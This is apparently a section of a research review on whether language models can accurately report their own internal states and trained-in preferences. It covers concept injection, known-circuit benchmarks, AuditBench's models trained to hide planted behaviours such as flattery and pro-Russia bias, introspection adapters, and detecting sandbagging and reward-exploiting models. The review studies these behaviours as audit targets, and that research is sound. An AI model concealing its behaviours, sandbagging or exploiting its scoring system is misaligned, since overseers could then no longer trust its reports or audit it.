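*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) offers a more deflating explanation of yes-or-no detection, that injections make a model more likely to answer yes to questions in general. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of Google's Gemma3-27B to see whether this fully explained its detections. They broke the model's computation into features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of input.

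They found a two-stage process. Some features, which they call gates, push the answer towards "No" by default. A very large number of earlier features each respond to a particular kind of change, and respond more strongly as the injection gets stronger. Together they suppress the gates, so the model can answer "Yes".

To test this account, Macar and colleagues injected concepts but set the strongest gates to the activity they have in an ordinary run. The detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from injected runs into ordinary ones, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of runs. Switching off the features that push most directly towards "Yes" made no meaningful difference. A general shift towards "yes" would not obviously produce this pattern. Naming the concept depended mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and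 Mahowald's results.

The ability also depends on how developers trained the model. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, with or without an injection. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, false alarms fell to about zero only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Training it on good responses alone didn't have this effect.

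Other training seems to hide the ability. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, on the theory that assistants learn to deny having thoughts. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% at a moderate injection strength, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights denied injections even though its inner layers carried a clear detection signal. When they added accurate information about AI introspection to the prompt, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the information.

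### Eight models that couldn't tell

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no useful detection of altered activations in eight open models with up to 15 billion weights. Ferrara altered activations at layer 16 while the models worked on ordinary test questions, then asked whether anything had changed. Ferrara matched each altered run with a sham run, asking the same question but changing nothing.

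Shams matter because some models give the same answer almost every time. One model from the French company Mistral reported a change in 95% of altered runs, but also in 90% of shams. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights always reported no change.

Ferrara scored the reports by AUROC, the probability that a report from an altered run indicates a change more strongly than a report from a sham, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs from these two models, enough data to rule out an advantage over chance of more than 0.0015. The other six models had at most 88 usable pairs each, so the evidence for them is weaker.

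The models' activations contained information about whether they had been altered. Ferrara trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to tell altered runs from shams. It was right 95.8% of the time for the Qwen model and 75% for the Mistral model, and it made no errors on test data from several later layers. Ferrara also fine-tuned the Qwen model to report alterations. The fine-tuned model correctly judged all 100 altered runs and all 100 shams, even though it hadn't seen those alterations in training. The scoring method can therefore detect accurate reporting.

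Some of the information even reached the untrained Qwen model's output. Its yes-or-no answers didn't show this, because it always answered that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence averaged 0.62 in altered runs and 0.86 in sham runs.

Ferrara's result is compatible with the successful experiments because the task was different. Most of the alterations masked, rescaled or replaced activations instead of adding a concept, so the models usually had no concept to name. The models also had to reply in a fixed data format, and Macar and colleagues found that a rigid format suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B, though not in Qwen3-235B. Ferrara did try other layers and other parts of the network in three of the models, with similar results. An ability to notice injected concepts evidently doesn't extend to every kind of internal change.

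Training a model to report injected concepts doesn't necessarily give it a general ability either. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small model until it detected every injected concept and named 84% of them. Training on detection alone improved naming only to a limited extent.

### Does noticing something odd count as introspection?

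Singh and colleagues argue that even successful detection doesn't establish introspection. In Lindsey's design, "my activations were altered" and "something about this is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model could succeed by noticing anything unusual. To separate the two, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but the researchers don't alter its activations.

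Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern: they detected some injections and very rarely reported one on ordinary trials. But they also frequently labelled gaslight trials as injections. The question may have caused these errors by offering only "injection" or "nothing" as answers, so the researchers added an option for manipulation through the prompt. Llama then performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma3-27B also failed this version. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on Claude because they would have needed access to its activations.

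Accuracy also can't show whether a model represents its internal states as its own, which Singh and colleagues require for introspection in the strong sense. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of its activations passed a threshold. Its reports would depend on its internal state, but it wouldn't represent that state as altered.

Singh and colleagues also criticise experiments in which researchers calculate a label for each sentence from a model's activations, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new sentences. A classifier that received only the network's initial encoding of the words did as well as the models, so the models could have labelled the sentences without consulting their own activations. When Singh and colleagues constructed labels that a sentence's meaning didn't help to predict, the models' accuracy fell almost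 to that of always guessing the more common label. Constructing the labels this way has the same purpose as drawing target weights at random.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection. They argue that it meets Lindsey's criteria if the report depends on the internal change, doesn't come from the model reading its own output, and isn't just a direct translation of the change into words.

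They also set a harder task. The model sees ten words, the experimenters inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model must say which. A general tendency to say "yes" wouldn't help it choose the right word. Three models with 4 to 12 billion weights picked the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. Zou and colleagues had kept the concepts that each model located best in earlier trials, so these rates are higher than they would be for typical concepts. Injecting random vectors of the same size didn't work, and neither did writing the concept's name in the text without an injection, which partly answers the gaslight objection.

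Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. One group affected whether the model reported a position, and the other affected which position it reported. When the researchers redirected the second group to a different position, that position became the most common answer.

These results are hard to explain by a vague sense that something is wrong. Still, a mechanism that checked each position for unusual activity might pass the test without representing that activity as its own, so the results don't meet Singh and colleagues' stricter condition. For someone who wants only grounded reports, that condition matters less than how little the reports contain. They show whether or where something changed, but rarely what it was.

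### A brief injection and a lasting preference

Concept injection and planted preferences test different abilities, so success on one says little about the other.

| | Concept injection | Planted preference |
|---|---|---|
| What the experimenter changes | Activations during one conversation | Network weights, through training |
| What the model should report | Whether there was an injection, and of what | How much each attribute counts |
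| Role in the model's behaviour | Draws the text towards a concept | Determines choices |
| Main route for causal bypassing | The vector influences the wording directly | Training stores a description |

A model seems to notice an injection because its activations don't fit the context. A preference created by fine-tuning, such as a dislike of floor space when choosing flats for Macbeth, is part of how the model normally makes that choice, so a mechanism that detects anomalies might have nothing to respond to, however strong the preference is. Lederman and Mahowald accept that other mechanisms may be more important for self-knowledge of preferences, and Lindsey leaves open whether injection could be extended to preferences.

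One experiment at Anthropic comes closer to planting a state that also guides behaviour. Wes Gurnee and colleagues replaced Claude's internal representation of "Spanish" with one for "French" while it processed a Spanish passage (described in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Claude then said that the passage was in French. It also gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and the franc as the country's old currency, so the planted state affected other reasoning as well as the report. Yet Claude kept writing in Spanish when it continued the passage, so its report matched its other answers but contradicted the language it wrote in.

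Researchers could try something similar with Macbeth by injecting a vector that makes the model favour high ceilings, estimating the new weights from its choices, and asking it to report them. Without training, the model couldn't have stored a description of the new weights. But the vector might also make the model more likely to write a large number beside "ceiling height", much as a vector for bread makes it more likely to write "bread". The same difficulty applies to the vector that made Bozoukov and colleagues' model both make risk-seeking choices and describe itself as risk-seeking.

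## Can planted behaviours validate interpretability tools and trained reporters?

Planted circuits and behaviours can show that a tool doesn't work, and they let researchers compare tools on cases with a known answer. They are weaker evidence of how well a tool works on models with nothing planted. This matters most for tools trained on planted cases, because such a tool can learn to describe a planted behaviour whether or not the model has one.

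Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that interpretability research often lacks ground truth. Researchers can supply it by building a network that computes its output by a known mechanism, or by training a model to behave in a known way without controlling the mechanism.

### Networks with a known circuit

A circuit is the set of parts and connections in a network that carries out a particular task. Researchers have several methods for finding circuits, but in an ordinary network they have no known correct circuit to check the results against. *Tracr* (2023) describes a program that turns short, human-readable code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Whoever wrote the code therefore knows what each part of the network does. The paper compares interpretability research without such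 networks to designing a microscope lens with nothing familiar to look at.

Unlike in trained networks, most of the weights and activations in these compiled networks are zero, so a method that works on them might fail on a normal network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits. They used interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which the two runs have different inputs. Suppose the intended circuit adds two numbers and doubles the sum. It should turn 2 and 3 into 10 in one run, and 4 and 5 into 18 in another. Copying the sum from the second run into the first should change the first run's output from 10 to 18. The researchers trained their main networks until every such swap in the validation data had the right effect.

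That wasn't enough to plant the circuit cleanly, because parts of the network outside it still affected the output. Gupta and colleagues also penalised the network whenever swapping values in those parts changed its answer. This serves the same purpose as comparing learned weights with target weights, which is to make sure the network contains what the experimenters meant to plant. When they set the outside parts to zero instead of swapping their values, some did affect the output, so the planted circuits may not be entirely accurate, although many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

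Known circuits can settle previously unclear comparisons between methods. On 16 of the networks, ACDC, which finds connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of the network it can switch off. Earlier tests on circuits worked out by hand had found little difference between the two. Attribution patching, the gradient shortcut described earlier, did poorly in its basic form, but a version that averages over several steps did about as well as ACDC. This gives some support to Atkinson and colleagues' use of several steps when they compared choosing and reporting.

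Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, show that researchers can miss a method's weaknesses when they have no known circuit to test it on. Their models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". In ordinary models, the researchers could measure only how closely a proposed circuit's behaviour matched the whole network's. In a model with a planted circuit, they could also calculate an AUROC for how well a method's scores separated true connections from false ones. The most direct method, which intervenes on every connection separately, found the circuits that best matched the behaviour of the language model GPT-2. In the model with the planted circuit, its AUROC was 0.28, below the 0.44 of random scores and far below the best method's 0.81. The comparison is imperfect, because the networks differ and the method is so slow that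 the researchers ran it on fewer examples, but the GPT-2 result alone gave no sign of a problem.

Each of these small networks performs a single task, whereas a language model performs many. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their networks won't work on the most advanced language models either, but they accept that success may not carry over. As with the simulated gambler, a pass shows only how a method does in the best case. Forcing a network more tightly to contain a particular circuit also lets experimenters know more about what it contains, but makes it less like a network that learned in the ordinary way.

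### From toy models to a language model

Parameter decomposition is one method that was tested on known mechanisms and then applied to unknown ones. It splits each matrix of network weights into a sum of simple pieces, trained so that only a few matter for any given input. In toy models, such methods have recovered known mechanisms, including some that don't line up with individual neurons or layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) applied an improved version to a small language model with 67 million weights. It found about 10,000 active pieces, with an average of 205 mattering at each position in the text.

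Nobody knows the correct pieces for this model, so Braun and colleagues tested the split by removing pieces classed as unimportant. Removing them all together would be too easy a test, because if one piece adds 5 to an activation and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing even though both are active. The researchers therefore want the output to stay the same whichever combination of unimportant pieces is removed, and they use an optimiser to search for the combination that changes it most. After 20 steps of this search, the output still somewhat resembled the original, but after 160 steps it no longer did. The researchers doubt, however, that a correct split would have to pass an unlimited search.

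They say that reproducing the model's output is necessary but not sufficient for a correct split. They got better evidence by using their account of how the model predicts emoticons to rewrite the weights involved, which changed the predictions as intended. This supports their account of that behaviour, but the behaviour is a very small part of what the model does. The toy models show that the method can find the right pieces when these are already known, but the language model may contain kinds of mechanism that no toy model has.

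### Several explanations for one network

Recovery tests of this kind assume that there is one right explanation to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 different circuits, each of which computed XOR perfectly on its own. Each circuit had an average of 536 valid interpretations, meaning ways to describe its neurons as logic gates.

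One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "on", and AND if the cutoff is 1.5. Both descriptions are valid if the rest of the circuit is consistent with either.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and using interchange interventions to test where each would fit in the network. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 ways in total of matching them to the network. As hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out either. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only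 up to about four gates.

This identifiability problem remains even when researchers can look inside the model, unlike the one in choice models. Méloux and colleagues could see every weight and activation, but how to describe them remained an open question.

Some of this variety is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail, and a circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. Two accounts at different levels can both be right, just as a route can be a list of streets or a list of towns. But the explanations that Méloux and colleagues found conflict at the same level of detail. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They accept that large language models may not have this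 problem, but think anyone who believes so should show why.

If several incompatible explanations fit a network equally well, an engineer can still use any of them that helps to predict or control it. The problem is harder for a researcher who wants to know whether a model's report describes the process behind its choice. Planting a behaviour avoids much of this difficulty, because a model that always picks the cheapest house does so whichever circuit is responsible.

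### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One copy always flatters the user, for example, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some copies on conversations that demonstrate it and others on 40,000 documents that describe it. The copies often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, some with a weaker method and others with a stronger one. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two methods of training against confession give 56 models.

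Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each one and submitted ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a separate model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations did less well. On average, they helped with document-trained models that had weaker training against confession, but slightly lowered success where that training was stronger.

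The way the researchers had trained the models made a large difference. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group, which was trained on documents and then less strongly against confession, and 22.2% for the hardest, which was trained on conversations and then more strongly against confession. A developer who tested a tool only on the easiest group would badly overestimate how well it works.

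Document-trained models also have an obvious route for causal bypassing, because they were trained on descriptions of their own behaviour. The text-continuation tool succeeded on 86.6% of investigations in the easiest group, perhaps partly by getting the models to reproduce those documents. The models trained on conversations more closely match the planted-preference experiments, in which the training examples never state the weights.

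### Asking a model what training changed

Researchers can also use planted behaviours as training data for a reporter. Goel and colleagues define a task of answering questions about how a fine-tuned copy of a model differs from the original, given both models. Experimenters who fine-tune the copies themselves know the answers in advance.

The first test used 4,760 copies of a model, each trained to talk about its own hidden topic, such as the NBA, only when a message begins with a secret code. A single adapter was trained on 4,660 of the copies to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" and tested on the other 100. On a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 without the adapter. Another model, guessing the topic from the answers to 20 ordinary questions, scored 1.38. The adapter didn't need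 the code, so it used information that ordinary conversation barely revealed.

The 100 test topics were new but involved the same kind of behaviour. The researchers trained a second adapter on copies that had learned a set of news stories, with the shared headline as the right answer. They then tested each adapter on the other's task.

| Adapter | Score on hidden topics | Score on news headlines |
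|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter was almost useless outside its own task. A test on new topics alone would not have revealed this, so a trained reporter needs testing on kinds of behaviour absent from its training.

### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger models and many more kinds of behaviour. They fine-tuned 682 copies, mostly of the Llama model that AuditBench uses, across eight categories of behaviour. One copy always buys the cheapest home, one adds mistakes when asked to fix spelling, and one downplays fire risks. For most categories, they instructed the original model to show the behaviour, collected its responses, and fine-tuned a copy on those responses without the instruction. They paired each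 copy with a first-person description of its behaviour, which served as the correct answer.

They then trained one low-rank adapter on many copies at once. When it is attached to copy i, each adapted layer uses the weights:

W + Δᵢ + A

W stands for the original weights, Δᵢ for the change that planted behaviour i, and A for the introspection adapter. Only A changes during this training, and every copy uses the same A. A therefore can't contain a stored description of a behaviour that first appears in a test. Apart from lucky guesses, a correct report of such a behaviour has to depend on Δᵢ. But Δᵢ may include a stored description as well as the behaviour, so causal bypassing remains possible.

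Shenoy and colleagues added a second stage of training to reduce invented reports. They held back a tenth of the behaviours, collected the adapter's reports on the copies with those behaviours, and had a language model score each report from 1 to 10 against the truth. They paired reports that scored at least 7 with reports that scored at least two points lower, and true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. They then trained the adapter on these pairs using direct preference optimisation. Correct reports became more common, including on AuditBench. The researchers suggest that this happened because the adapter invented less, but their comparison doesn't include a count of false reports.

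On AuditBench, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, against 53% with the next-best tool in the same comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text continuation in their revised results, so the adapter's lead may be smaller. The adapter also produced a correct report at least once for 50 of the 56 models, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because an adapter that mentioned a certain behaviour in 1% of its answers, whatever model it was attached to, would produce at least one match in 100 questions 63% of the time.

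Other tests are better evidence that the adapter works on unfamiliar behaviours. The researchers secretly trained nine models to comply with encoded harmful requests, a behaviour unlike any in the adapter's training. A summary of the adapter's reports included the right behaviour among its five guesses 57.8% of the time, although the reports never mentioned the encoding. Another model had learned 52 ways to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. It revealed 16 of them with the adapter and two without it, but never the goal behind them. The adapter reported a behaviour in only 8% to 10% of answers when the original model already had it before the adapter's training began, compared with 22% to 26% when the researchers had added it afterwards.

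A much simpler intervention produces part of the effect. On a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights, adding one trained vector to the activations at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Shenoy and colleagues infer that the model already had the information and needed only light prompting to report it. In a small later test with the released adapter, a steering vector computed from unrelated role-playing prompts matched the adapter's detection rate, which suggests that the adapter works partly by putting the model in a role that talks freely about its quirks. In the same set of experiments, starting the adapter's answer with misleading words made it confess falsely almost every time, although the original model was also easy to mislead.

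In a conference abstract, Shenoy and colleagues describe the result as "faithful introspection", but in the full paper they don't claim introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

### Reports about nothing

The clearest figures on false reports concern sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Shenoy and colleagues tried an adapter on two models that other researchers had trained to sandbag. It claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about them, and in 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models, which were not trained to sandbag. A single claim is weak evidence. If one model in ten sandbagged, it would raise the probability that a given model sandbags from 10% to about 19%. More answers would help if the rates were stable from model to model, but two sandbagging models are too few to show that, and the researchers had no harmless fine-tuned model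 for comparison. The adapter also got the details mostly wrong, tending to describe models that fail on some topic unless the user supplies a password, as in its own training examples.

On the original Llama model, which had no planted behaviours, many of the adapter's reports were inventions based on behaviours from the adapter's training. A false report can also outrank a true one. In one published list of five guesses about a model that accepts coded harmful requests, the correct behaviour came second, after the claim that the model downplays medical emergencies, which is one of the adapter's common inventions.

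The training helps to explain this. Every copy had a planted behaviour, so the adapter never saw a case where the right answer was that nothing unusual had been planted. AuditBench doesn't expose the problem, because nine wrong guesses don't lower the score if the tenth is right. Testing the adapter on models with nothing planted would expose it, especially if experimenters fine-tuned those models on ordinary conversations by the same method as the others. How often the adapter reported a planted behaviour in them would be its baseline rate of false reports.

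Besides shams, Ferrara's controls for reports about altered activations included random alterations with a similar impact and an observer who could see only the model's text. For an introspection adapter, the equivalents would be harmless fine-tuning that changes the model about as much as planting a behaviour does, and another model that predicts the planted behaviour from the same conversation.

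Shenoy and colleagues did include questions that sometimes have the answer "no" in a training mixture. An adapter trained on it was over 90% accurate at judging whether a model had a particular behaviour. This is promising, but ruling out one behaviour is easier than recognising that a model has none.

The mix of training cases also affects the reports. When the researchers included models with harmless personas in training, the average rate of correct reports of AuditBench's harmful behaviours fell from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because the adapter had become biased towards harmless answers. A prior taken from the wrong population has a similar effect.

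Training on more categories of behaviour helps less with unfamiliar kinds of behaviour than with familiar ones. On the 14-billion-weight model, increasing the number of training categories from one to seven raised correct reports of new behaviours in familiar categories from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off.

### Naming a behaviour and estimating a weight

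In all these tests, a tool has to name a behaviour, which is easier than estimating a quantity. Under the grading instructions that Shenoy and colleagues used, "I have issues with response length" would count as a correct report from a model that writes overly long answers, although it doesn't say whether the answers are too long or too short. By that standard, a report that Macbeth cares about quiet would be correct even if it had the direction wrong.

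The number of possible answers also differs greatly. AuditBench has 14 behaviours, although the investigator doesn't get the list. Five attribute weights, each rounded to the nearest ten between −100 and +100, have about four million combinations. The copy that always buys the cheapest home has the simplest kind of preference, with all the weight on one attribute. An adapter could describe that preference perfectly without being able to report that ceiling height counts for twice as much as walkability.

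Goel and colleagues did ask for one exact value, the three-digit code that activates each hidden topic. They retrained their adapter to report these codes, but it got none of 100 right on any of five models. A random guess would be right once in a thousand. They suggest that a network that has learned to recognise a code may have no easy way to produce it. Attribute weights may be easier to report, since the network has to use them in every choice, and Plunkett and colleagues got informative numbers from their models. But a high score for naming topics doesn't imply that a reporter can recover values.

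The same standard applies to Plunkett and colleagues' training on correct reports. The test characters had new weights and products, but every preference was a weighted sum of five attributes. A harder test would use a different kind of rule. For example, Macbeth might reject any flat below a certain ceiling height and then take the quietest one left. A model that had learned only to fill in five numbers could not describe that rule correctly.

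## Do results on planted preferences carry over to a model's own preferences?

Some results may carry over, but the evidence is weaker than for planted preferences. After training on correct reports of planted preferences, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also got better at reporting preferences that nobody had planted. They may have learned more about themselves, or only how to express common sense on the right scale.

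Hardly anyone needs a model to report a planted preference, since the experimenter already knows it. People want to know about a model's native preferences, which show in its choices although nobody deliberately trained them in. Researchers hope to test a model's reports where the answer is known and then trust them where it isn't, much as psychologists use a fitting routine on real people after it has passed a recovery study. Psychologists treat a pass as a best case, because the routine may do worse on real people.

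### Experiment 3: new characters

Plunkett and colleagues took the models that had learned the 100 planted preferences in Experiment 1 and gave them 100 new characters, each with a new kind of decision. Jean Valjean, for example, chooses between cereals. No training example had covered these characters, so the models had to rely on whatever they already assumed about them.

Each model made 100 decisions for each character, twice as many as in Experiment 1, and the researchers again used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those decisions. They also asked the models to report these weights, before and after training on correct reports. This time the training could cover all 100 original characters, because none of them appeared in the test.

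| Correlation between fitted and reported weights | Before training on reports | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, planted preferences | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o, native preferences | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, planted preferences | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini, native preferences | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The average improvement on native preferences was at least about as large as the improvement on planted ones (95% interval 0.21 to 0.35). Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the training generalises. The result does rule out the possibility that the models had only learned to retrieve descriptions stored during planting, because the native preferences were never planted.

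### Common sense and minus signs

Native preferences have no target weights to check the regression against. For the cereals, the regression's estimate therefore has to serve as the ground truth, and no other number in the experiment would reveal an error in it.

The lack of random weights is a bigger problem, because common sense can help a model a great deal in describing its native preferences. A model may choose cheap cereal for Valjean because most people like to save money, and then report for the same reason that a high price counts against a cereal. The report would be accurate, but someone who had never seen the model's choices could have written it. Atkinson and colleagues suspected that this was also true of the reports their models gave before any preferences were planted.

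Common sense alone could produce a high score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's weights correlate at 0.80 with what most people want, and its reports at 0.85. If nothing else connects the weights and the reports, they will correlate at 0.80 × 0.85, or 0.68, compared with the 0.71 that GPT-4o scored after training.

The models had common sense before the training too, so it can't explain the improvement unless the training changed how they expressed it. The unexplained minus signs on the answer scale could be the reason, as they could for planted preferences. Here is a model that knows its cereal preferences perfectly but takes the question to be about importance:

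| Attribute | Weight in choices | Reported importance |
|---|---|---|
| Price | −60 | 60 |
| Sugar | −40 | 40 |
| Fibre | +50 | 50 |
| Protein | +70 | 70 |
| Crunchiness | +20 | 20 |

The two columns correlate at only 0.16. If the model learns to put a minus sign in front of anything it wants less of, the correlation rises to 1, even though the model has learned nothing new about its preferences. Training on reports should teach this well, because the 100 correct answers contain 500 random weights, about half of them negative.

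The scores before training fit this explanation but don't confirm it. The models described native preferences no better than planted ones, although common sense could help only with the native ones. This could be because they often predicted correctly what Valjean would want but put it on the scale wrongly. It could also be because their native preferences were less consistent and harder for a regression to estimate.

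An additional control group could test whether learning the numerical scale explains why reports of native preferences improve after training. Researchers could train another copy of the model on examples in which the prompt describes a stranger's tastes in words and the correct answer turns them into numbers. This would teach the scale without teaching the model anything about itself. If reports of native preferences improved just as much, learning the scale would be enough to explain the gain.

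Another test would compare the two models with each other. If GPT-4o gives sugar a weight of −20 and GPT-4o-mini gives it −60, GPT-4o should report a less negative number than GPT-4o-mini. The test would correlate the differences in reported weights with the differences in fitted weights, since subtracting one model's weights from the other's cancels out any common sense the models share. Differences between noisy estimates are noisier than the estimates themselves, but Experiment 3 has 500 attributes to correlate across.

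A model trained to report weights could also learn to infer likely weights from a decision's description, much as the models in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* seem to have predicted their activations from the text. Singh and colleagues add that fine-tuning experiments show which abilities training can produce, which may differ from those the model already had.

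### Traces of narrow training

Planted preferences may also be unusually easy to report because of how researchers plant them. Researchers usually do this by narrow fine-tuning, which is training on many examples about the same thing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this changes a network's activations even on text unrelated to the training.

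Researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, and subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the first five positions. They averaged the differences and translated the averages into words. They also added the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated requests. One model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. The words for its average difference included "cat" and "kitty". When the researchers amplified the difference, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista with a line about "cozy cat coffee".

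To measure how much the traces reveal, the researchers had GPT-5 investigate 33 models with planted facts or behaviours, built from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion weights. GPT-5 identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models when it had the traces and five questions to each model, compared with 39% when it had 50 questions and no traces.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a network can improve its predictions by shifting its activations toward baking whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the relevant part of the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's. Predictions of the training text got worse in all three models tested, and predictions of ordinary text got better in two of them. Broad training of the kind that turns a network into a chat assistant left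 little or no trace. A native preference that came from such training may therefore be much harder to find than a planted one.

This evidence concerns outside tools, and a model reporting on itself might not use the traces. Plunkett and colleagues' design also seems less exposed to the problem than most. A trace reflects what the training examples have in common, and their examples covered 100 characters with unrelated random weights. The examples share the task of choosing between two products, which reveals nothing about whether Macbeth likes high ceilings. The risk is greater for Atkinson and colleagues' small adapters, which learned one character each, and for introspection adapters, whose training copies had one behaviour each. Neither paper on planted preferences looks for such traces.

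Researchers disagree about how to avoid these traces. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the training data, even one part in ten weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. However, some models then absorbed the planted facts less well. Using fewer training examples had the same two effects.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, got less consistent results from mixing in unrelated data. They planted three harmless behaviours, including a preference for Italian food, in two small models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that all models trained to have the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the behaviours with a tool that answers questions about a model's activations. Adding an equal amount of unrelated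 data made the behaviour harder to identify in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

Two other changes worked better. The first was to mix the examples into a stage of the model's ordinary assistant training instead of adding them afterwards. The second was to train a different starting model on conversations written by the model with the planted behaviour. The tool identified the behaviour in 16.3% of attempts on models trained the second way, compared with 41.1% on models in which the behaviour was planted directly. The behaviours were about equally strong in both groups, so a tool's score evidently depends partly on how the model acquired the behaviour.

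### When the chooser doesn't add up weights

Planted preferences are also simple. Each one consists of five weights, the choices follow from a weighted sum, and the training examples never contradict one another. Atkinson and colleagues left out small adapters whose learned weights correlated with the targets at less than 0.9, partly to make sure that the remaining adapters chose by something close to a weighted sum. Nobody can filter native preferences this way, and a model's own choices may not follow a weighted sum at all.

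Suppose a model chooses the cheaper of two flats unless the rents are within 5% of each other, in which case it chooses the quieter one. It ignores floor area, ceiling height and natural light. Rents are spread evenly between £1,000 and £2,000, so the model chooses the quieter flat in about 15% of random pairs because their rents are close enough.

A logistic regression still returns a weight for every attribute. By a rough calculation, rent gets −100 and quiet gets +16, while the others get about zero, give or take a few points of chance variation. These weights predict about 96% of the model's choices on new pairs, so the researcher has no obvious reason to suspect that they misdescribe the process. (This is misspecification, the problem of fitting a model that differs from the one that produced the data.)

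A truthful report would be a sentence about rents within 5%. Plunkett and colleagues' procedure would discard it as invalid, because it accepts only five numbers. If the model had to give numbers for the pair in front of it, its truthful answer would depend on the pair:

| Attribute | Fitted weight | Truthful report, rents far apart | Truthful report, rents within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | −100 | −100 | 0 |
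| Quiet | +16 | 0 | +100 |
| Each of the other three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with fitted weights | | 0.99 | 0.39 |

The report about the close pair is correct but scores poorly, while a false report that quiet always counts about a sixth as much as rent would score perfectly. Averaging the answers to many prompts would hide the problem, because the truthful reports would average about −85 for rent and +15 for quiet, nearly the same as the fitted weights. The score would then be excellent, and the researcher would conclude that the model had accurately described a weighing process it never used.

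According to *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, psychologists in the 1970s and 1980s mistakenly assumed that everyone chooses by a weighted sum, and so probably misjudged how well people know their own minds. In the newer research, only 40% of people chose that way, so the researchers also fitted six simpler methods and asked people which shortcuts they had taken. People's answers were only weakly related to the fitted shortcuts, with standardised slopes of 0.22 to 0.27, compared with 0.52 to 0.74 for attribute weights. People can apparently know how much each attribute matters to them without knowing much about how they combine the attributes to make a choice.

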